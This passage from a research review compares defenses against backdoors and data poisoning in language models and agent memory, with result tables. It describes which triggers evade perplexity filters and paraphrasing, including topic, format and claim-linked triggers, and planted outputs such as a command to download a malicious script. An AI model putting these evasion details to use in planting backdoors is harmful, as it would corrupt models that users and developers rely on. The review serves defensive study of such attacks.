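|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 4% | 40% | 56% | 100% |
| Phrase | 62% | 28% | 24% | 100% |
| Long text | 71% | 18% | 99% | 100% |

Across all the models and both collections of harmful requests, the averages were 46% to 62% for ONION, 20% to 37% for deletion and 31% to 76% for paraphrase.

ONION did worst against single-word triggers, the kind it was designed for. On the second collection of requests it caught none of them, and its AUROC of 43.1% means that prompts without the trigger usually scored higher than prompts with it. Many ordinary prompts contain a name or technical term that is improbable under GPT-2, and a trigger word stands out only if it is less probable than all of these.

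Two differences may explain why ONION did better on longer triggers in this test but failed against fixed sentences. The phrase in this test was a string of invented Latin-sounding names rather than fluent English. The task was also easier, because a detector needs to find only one suspicious word, while a cleaner has to delete enough of the trigger to disable it.

The paraphrase method shows why comparing answers is difficult for chat models. With the phrase trigger on Mistral and the second collection of requests, its AUROC was 87.9%, yet it caught no attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. So at least a few ordinary prompts scored higher than every attack. These were presumably harmless questions, since a model's long answer may be worded quite differently when the question is reworded, while a refusal changes little.

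All three methods also did poorly when the trigger was a sentence structure, with AUROCs of 75.8% for ONION, 65.5% for paraphrase and 44.6% for deletion. BEAT reached 93.7%, or 96.5% when it used three harmful requests as probes instead of one.

BEAT does better because it checks the model's response to a harmful probe that BEAT supplies, instead of the answer to the user's prompt. It samples the first ten words of ten replies. Refusals are similar whatever the user asks, so changes in them are easy to measure. But BEAT works only for backdoors that weaken refusals, so it would miss a trigger that makes the model recommend a product.

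### Perplexity and a planted command

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, tested perplexity on a different kind of backdoor, which makes the model output a fixed command to download and run a malicious script. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 10% poisoned data on two multiple-choice datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, and on the conversation dataset UltraChat. The triggers were rare words, sentence structure and three literary styles.

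Their perplexity baseline flagged a prompt if its perplexity was unusual compared with clean data. For ONION, they ran the model on the cleaned prompt and counted an attack as caught if the malicious output disappeared. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, then the percentage of clean prompts wrongly flagged, averaged over the five triggers.

| Dataset | Perplexity | ONION | ConfGuard |
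|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 88.87 / 53.04 | 3.93 / 9.87 | 99.43 / 1.65 |
| UltraChat | 54.31 / 15.01 | 19.50 / 3.20 | 99.30 / 5.27 |
| CommonsenseQA | 89.82 / 63.43 | 5.08 / 6.36 | 97.00 / 7.77 |

Perplexity caught most attacks on the multiple-choice datasets only by flagging more than half of the clean prompts. For rare words on SIQA, it flagged 99.16% of triggered prompts and 97.49% of clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them. It did better against the syntactic trigger, flagging 96.47% of triggered prompts on CommonsenseQA and 13.93% of clean ones. SCPN, the paraphrasing network that produces this trigger, often garbles the text it rewrites, and the damage is probably worse for a multiple-choice question than for a film review.

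The false-alarm rates are suspicious, though. The share of clean CommonsenseQA prompts flagged ranged from 9.68% to 98.75% depending on the trigger, but a clean prompt's perplexity doesn't depend on the attack. The threshold must have varied between attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't adjust it that way.

ONION caught 54.22% of the rare-word attacks on UltraChat but under 4% on the other two datasets. These results are far worse than in the BERT tests, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Their measure is stricter than the one in *Probe before You Talk* because it counts a detection only if ONION's deletions stop the attack. ONION's false-alarm rates mean little under this measure because deletions can't stop a malicious command that a clean prompt never produced.

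ConfGuard monitors the model's output rather than its prompt. It stops the output when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. A model that has seen the same planted sentence thousands of times reproduces it with near certainty, whereas ordinary writing soon reaches a point where several words are plausible. A planted output of one or two words would be too short to detect this way.

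ConfGuard also added almost no delay. An answer took 5.42 seconds without a defense, 5.44 with ConfGuard, 7.33 with the perplexity check and 10.94 with ONION. These answers stopped at 50 tokens, so the prompt checks would add proportionally less delay to longer ones.

### Filtering the data before fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a chat model on someone else's data can run the same defenses on the training examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 2 7B on two Chinese-English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*. The attacker had added a malicious sentence to a small share of the answers.

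Chen and colleagues used ONION to discard examples instead of cleaning them, with the threshold at 0. It found every example with a rare-word trigger and reduced the ASR to zero. But it also discarded 76.5% and 85.4% of the clean translation examples and 58.7% of the clean question-answering examples. At this threshold, a single slightly awkward word gets an example discarded, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. Translation quality, measured by word overlap with the reference on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 52.4 to 47.3 on one dataset and from 48.8 to 46.3 on the other. The loss is modest for so much discarded data, so the filter might suit someone with examples to spare. They don't report results for ONION against their other two triggers.

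They also translated the training prompts into another language and back, leaving the answers unchanged. The table shows the results on the first translation dataset, IWSLT 2017.

| Trigger | Triggers removed | ASR, no defense | ASR, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 52.1% | 91.8% | 81.6% |
| Two interjections together | 98.7% | 91.0% | 72.4% |
| Syntax | 55.0% | 90.1% | 77.8% |

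Removing almost every pair of interjections lowered the attack success rate by less than 20 points. On the question-answering data, back-translation removed 98.0% of the pairs, but the attack success rate fell only from 98.7% to 96.7%. Chen and colleagues point out that the malicious answers remain in the data, so the model still learns to give them and may learn the translator's wording as a new trigger. Back-translation also lowered translation quality on IWSLT from 52.4 to between 37.3 and 42.0, although question answering improved.

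Their own filter compares each answer with the output of a small model trained for the same task, then groups the suspicious answers by vocabulary. Poisoned answers cluster tightly because they share the malicious sentence. In the main tests, the filter found 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples without discarding any clean ones, and the ASR fell to zero. Like ConfGuard, it relies on the attacker wanting the same output every time.

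### Backdoors in an agent's memory

An AI agent with long-term memory takes notes on its conversations and looks them up later. In the attack described in *MemPoison*, the attacker gets the agent to store a note that contains a trigger and a false claim, without changing the model's weights. A later request containing the trigger retrieves the note.

Many memory systems already rewrite what they store, using a language model to pick out and summarize the important facts. This works much like a paraphrase defense. The table gives the range of ASRs across a personal, a medical and a financial agent, both for systems that store text word for word and for three that rewrite it (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0).

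| Attack | Stored word for word | Rewritten before storage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger simply attached to the claim | 48–91% | 0–18% |
| Trigger tied to the claim by meaning | 92–99% | 77–95% |

When the trigger is unrelated to the claim, the rewriting model drops it as noise or moves it to a separate note. Neither edit makes sense when the trigger is part of the claim. The surviving triggers also resemble names of people, places or organizations, which a careful paraphraser copies exactly.

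An explicit paraphrase defense produced the same pattern. The researchers had a language model reword every note before storage and every request before the search, and they tested four different paraphrasers. The simple attack succeeded 4% of the time with one paraphraser and 0% with the other three. AgentPoison, an earlier attack with an optimized trigger, had a 0% success rate with all four. The attack that tied the trigger to the claim still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time. In the tests of these three attacks, the agents answered 76% to 84% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86% to 94% in the main experiments for agents with no attack and no paraphrasing.

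The perplexity filter stopped the simple attack at its strictest setting but only weakened this one. Tightening the limit from 200 to 75 cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 40%, lower than with paraphrasing, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 71% because the filter also removed useful notes.

A model that judges the content of a note may do better than either defense. The researchers tried the attack on Hermes, an open-source agent in which the same model answers requests and decides what to remember. The attack success rate was 100% with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 and Kimi-k2.5, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate test where Claude Opus 4.6 only answered requests and another system wrote the notes, the rate was 88%. So Claude was much better at refusing to store the malicious note than at ignoring one already in its memory. This protection came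 from judging what the note said, which neither a perplexity filter nor a paraphraser does.

### When the trigger is the topic

Wang and colleagues distinguish triggers that an attacker types from triggers that an unsuspecting user types. In the second case, a politician's name could make a model produce propaganda for anyone who asks about that politician. The attacker doesn't need to alter the prompt, so the defender has no inserted text to find.

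*AutoBackdoor* provides the clearest tests of such semantic triggers. Li and colleagues had an AI agent choose a natural trigger and write the poisoned examples. In one test, the phrase "fast food" made the model recommend McDonald's, and in another, questions about AI companies made it call McDonald's a famous AI company. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B were 96.34% and 98.33%.

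Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the poisoned prompts in the recommendation test. It caught nearly all of those with rare words and 40% to 70% of those with two subtler triggers from earlier work, but as few as 5% to 8% of those with the natural trigger. This is unsurprising because a triggered prompt, here a question about fast food, reads like any other prompt on the subject. Perplexity defenses should do no better for the same reason.

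Defenses that act on the model or its output also did badly. Further training on clean data, pruning, CROW (which retrains the model to keep its internal states consistent) and CleanGen left ASRs of 71% to 90% in the recommendation test and 69% to 93% in the false-claim test. CleanGen replaces words that are far more probable under the suspect model than under a trusted one. It had reduced the ASR of Liu and colleagues' planted sentence to zero, but it left an ASR of 90.20% in the false-claim test.

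The recommendation figures probably overstate the backdoor's effect. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the answer mentioned McDonald's in a meaningful way, but a model without a backdoor would often do so when asked about fast food, and they don't report how often. The false-claim test is better evidence because few clean models would list McDonald's among AI companies.

They did not test ONION or paraphrasing, so we can only infer how well either would work. ONION would be unlikely to delete "fast food" from a question about where to eat, and if it did, the question would lose its subject. A faithful paraphrase also has to keep the topic, and in the hardware-code tests the trigger word "security" often remained even after GPT-5's rewording.

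Paraphrasing might still help if the backdoor depends on the exact phrase. Li and colleagues instructed the agent to use the same trigger wording in every poisoned example, so the model may have learned two words instead of a topic. In that case, a paraphrase that says "burger chains" could avoid the backdoor. If the model learned the topic, a paraphrase could avoid the trigger only by changing what the user asked.

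## Is it better to rewrite the training data than the input?

A defender who paraphrases incoming text has to remove the trigger every time an attacker uses it. Someone who trains the model can paraphrase the training examples instead. If the paraphrase drops "bb" from a poisoned film review, the model trains on the attacker's label without the trigger, so it can't learn to connect the two. A later input containing "bb" should then get an ordinary answer, and users' text reaches the model unchanged.

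Anyone who trains a model, or fine-tunes one on other people's data, can do this, but people who receive a finished model can't.

Removing the trigger leaves the attacker's label or answer in place. A few wrongly labeled reviews add only a little noise to a classifier's training data, but a malicious answer can still teach a chat model something harmful. This is why most attacks in the fine-tuning tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues still worked after back-translation had removed nearly every trigger of one kind.

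### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna tested rewriting the training data. They used a clean-label attack, in which poisoned examples keep their correct labels, as in *Kallima*. Such an attack needs more poisoned examples. With BERT on SST-2, reaching 100% ASR took almost 3,000, compared with fewer than 300 when the attacker could also change labels.

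Gupta and Krishna tested a paraphraser that translated text into French and back against a backdoor triggered by the rare word "cf". They paraphrased only the incoming text, then both the training data and the incoming text. They used two datasets, SST-2 and MNLI. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Defense | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ASR | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ASR |
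|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 100% | 84.3% | 100% |
| ONION | 56.2% | 29.3% | 59.9% | 18.2% |
| Rewriting the input | 85.8% | 42.2% | 79.2% | 22.5% |
| Rewriting the training data and the input | 87.4% | 35.2% | 82.1% | 13.4% |

On both datasets, rewriting the training data and the input together gave higher accuracy and lower ASR than rewriting the input alone. Accuracy probably rose because the classifier had trained on translated text and so handled translated inputs better. But rewriting the input accounted for about nine-tenths of the total fall in ASR. Gupta and Krishna didn't test rewriting the training data alone, so their results don't show which works better on its own.

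Part of the remaining attack success rate (ASR) is ordinary error. If the SST-2 classifier errs equally often on positive and negative reviews, and the trigger always works when it survives translation, the backdoor still worked on about 33% of negative reviews when only the input was rewritten, and on about 26% when the training data was rewritten too. On MNLI, the backdoor may have had little effect left. The classifier was wrong on 17.9% of ordinary pairs, and if half of those errors produced the attacker's label, they would account for about 9 of the 13.4 points of ASR.

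The backdoor may have lasted on SST-2 because the same translator rewrote both the training data and the inputs. If it tends to copy "cf" in certain sentences, the trigger survives in some training examples and later in similar inputs. Gupta and Krishna don't report how often "cf" survived.

ONION's accuracy of 56.2% on SST-2 is barely better than guessing, whereas in other tests on that dataset ONION lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Gupta and Krishna suggest that the original ONION tests used longer triggers, which are easier to disable. But Qi and colleagues also inserted a single word into each SST-2 sentence. Trigger length also can't explain lost accuracy on text without a trigger, though a threshold that deleted far too many words could. These figures are therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing beats ONION.

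People who control training can also defend a model without rewriting the data. The best defense in the study split the SST-2 training data into 100 parts, trained a classifier on each, and used their combined predictions to train a final one. Each poisoned example could influence only one of the 100 classifiers. This left an ASR of 13.3% with 87.7% accuracy on SST-2 and, using 20 parts, an ASR of 10.2% with 79.9% accuracy on MNLI. But training 20 classifiers on SST-2 took 13.2 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for one.

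### Open-book benign rewriting

A backdoored chat model may learn to obey harmful requests, so a faithful paraphrase that drops the trigger still leaves a harmful request in the data. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) instead have a language model rewrite each training example into something harmless. They call this open-book benign rewriting (OBBR) because the rewriter can consult harmless examples.

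For each training example, a small text-similarity model finds the three closest matches in UltraFeedback, a dataset that Halloran and Bhatt treat as harmless. The rewriter is told that an attacker has added harmful content to the query and is asked for a safe version. It then receives the three matches, followed by the example. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual on the rewritten data. The rewriter was an 8-billion-parameter model modified not to refuse requests, presumably because a refusal would be useless as a rewrite.

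Halloran and Bhatt tested OBBR on five attacks from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of backdoor attacks and defenses for large language models. All five triggers were inserted words or phrases that made the model comply with harmful requests. Each attack used 800 training examples, half of them poisoned. The table shows the ASR averaged over the five attacks.

| Defense | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
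|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 84.2% | 74.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 50.3% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| OBBR's instruction without examples | 45.9% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| OBBR | 31.2% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| CleanGen | 59.6% | 56.0% | 14.7% | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| CROW | 68.8% | 63.2% | 76.1% | 66.3% | 68.6% |

Plain paraphrasing achieved about three-quarters of OBBR's reduction in attack success rate (ASR). Telling the rewriter to remove malicious content made almost no difference on average, but adding the retrieved examples lowered the ASR by another 9.5 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, OBBR was only 2.4 points better than plain paraphrasing.

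*Be Kind, Rewrite* reports in its abstract that OBBR improves safety by 51% on average over the best earlier defenses. This is a relative reduction in ASR. The four earlier defenses left an average ASR of about 64%, so OBBR's was about 33 percentage points lower, and nearly a third of attacks still worked against it.

Rewriting the training data was quick. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting the data with OBBR, training the model and running the test took 6.48 minutes. The equivalent time was 4.68 minutes without a defense, 9.15 with CROW and 33.67 with CleanGen. At the same speed, rewriting 52,000 examples would take a little over an hour. The defender does this only once, whereas rewriting the input or using CleanGen slows every answer.

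To measure the effect on usefulness, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a clean set of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the four models on it. OBBR raised the average score across seven standard benchmarks by roughly 0 to 1.5 points. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning that a model acquires before fine-tuning, so they wouldn't detect much of any damage to the fine-tuning data. They don't measure whether details survive the rewriting, which a company fine-tuning a model on contracts or medical notes would need to know. They also don't measure whether the defended models refuse more harmless requests.

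### What the two theorems assume

Halloran and Bhatt prove that a rewriter is strictly more likely to be in a "benign" state when it has harmless examples in its context. They use this to prove that its output is also strictly more likely to be harmless.

The proof treats the rewriter as having a hidden state that is either benign (B) or malicious (M). Write b for the retrieved examples, c⁺ for the context with them and c⁻ for the context without them. Bayes' theorem then gives

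p(B | c⁺) / p(M | c⁺) = [ p(b | B) / p(b | M) ] × p(B | c⁻) / p(M | c⁻)

If the ratio in square brackets is above 1, the examples raise the odds of the benign state. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 3 raises the probability of the benign state from 50% to 75%, but a ratio of 1.02 raises it only to about 50.5%. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

This all depends on the ratio being above 1. Halloran and Bhatt infer that it is because the examples come from a harmless dataset, but that doesn't follow. The ratio compares the probabilities the rewriter assigns to the examples in each state, and the retrieval step picks the examples that most resemble the suspect text. The closest match to a harmful question about medicines might be a harmless question about medicines, which could be about as probable in either state, giving a ratio near 1.

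The model of the rewriter is also simplified. It assumes that the context affects the output only through the hidden state, but a rewriter can also copy an example's wording or subject. The second theorem requires the benign state to produce harmless text strictly more often than the malicious state does, but the proof assumes only that it does so at least as often.

The theorems don't account for triggers. They treat a harmless request as benign even if it still contains the trigger phrase, and the proof doesn't cover what a model learns from it. The better evidence for retrieval is experimental, since OBBR beat the same instruction without examples on all four models.

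### What happens to the answers

Halloran and Bhatt don't say whether OBBR rewrites the answers as well as the requests. The algorithm rewrites each "training sample", but the instruction to the rewriter mentions only a query.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which uses the same kind of data as BackdoorLLM, explains that the clean half consists of the same harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. If the rewriter removes the trigger and softens the request but leaves the answers unchanged, the two halves end up with nearly identical requests, answered harmfully in one half and refused in the other. The model would then learn to refuse some of the time, with or without a trigger, and the ASR would fall.

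Ordinary fine-tuning data wouldn't include a matching refusal for every poisoned answer, so the defense might work less well on it. Testing OBBR on a poisoned dataset of mostly everyday questions would show how much the refusals contributed.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining 30.7% comes from the backdoor, because the test counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. On BackdoorLLM's version of the test, unpoisoned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models scored 31.65% and 83.21% on requests with a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt don't report this baseline for their four models. OBBR removed almost all of the backdoor's effect if the baseline was near 30%, but left a substantial backdoor if it was near zero.

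### Poisoning without a trigger

Halloran and Bhatt also tested poison with no trigger, which teaches the model to obey harmful requests. They mixed 100 harmful examples into 4,900 harmless ones and measured how often the fine-tuned models complied with requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of 323 harmful prompts.

| Model | Before poisoning | No defense | Plain paraphrase | OBBR's instruction without examples | OBBR |
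|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 54.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 64.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 49.2% | 33.4% |

Plain paraphrasing did nothing for the two Llama models and helped the Qwen models only modestly, because the poison here is the harmful content itself, which a good paraphrase keeps. Retrieval helped far more than it had against the backdoors, lowering the average from about 60% to 31%. The two Qwen models ended fairly close to where they started, but the Llama models still complied about ten times as often as at the start, or more.

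Defenses against ordinary backdoors can also create poison of this kind by removing the trigger but leaving the harmful answer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured what survives when GPT-4o-mini rewrites web pages in the style of Wikipedia. Some developers already rewrite pretraining text this way to improve its quality. In pages carrying a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of cases and the harmful answer in 70.0%. Most of the harmful answers left in the training data would therefore have no trigger.

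Artificial poison survived much less often. Passages of random characters, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, remained in only 1.2% of pages. Souly and colleagues found that the success of such an attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, so a low survival rate makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. An attacker would have to get about 21,000 poisoned documents into the data for 250 to remain.

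### Triggers that survive the rewriting

Halloran and Bhatt didn't test an adaptive attacker, and all five of their triggers were the inserted kind that paraphrasing removes best. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate new training examples from poisoned multiple-choice questions, then checked which triggers remained.

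| Trigger | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Rare words | 0% |
| Invisible characters | 0–0.8% |
| Format of the answer options | 100% |
| Questions about AI | 99.6–100% |

The format and topic triggers had ASRs of at least 99.4% after training on the rewritten questions. Rewriting a question does not require changing its format or topic. OBBR's instruction to remove malicious content might not help with a question about AI, because the question is harmless and the poison is in the wrong answer attached to it.

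Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested poison with no visible sign. A language model instructed to favor a person, country or religion wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers removed every answer that hinted at the preference. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. When GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer before fine-tuning, the share of test questions on which GPT-4.1 named the favored subject fell from an average of 57% to 39%, and for GPT-4.1 mini it fell from 60% to 33%. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates them, but more than half of the effect remained.

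### The rewriter's own influence

A defender who rewrites a whole dataset lets one model influence every training example. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only faithful paraphrases that didn't mention dolphins. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on these paraphrases named the dolphin as its favorite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The effect was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was much weaker for three of the other four animals they tried, and they tested only one model as both rewriter and student.

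Checking the rewritten text wouldn't have caught this, so the defender needs a rewriter they can trust. That is a particular concern for methods like OBBR, whose rewriter had lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Halloran and Bhatt don't examine whether any of that loss carries over to the models they train.
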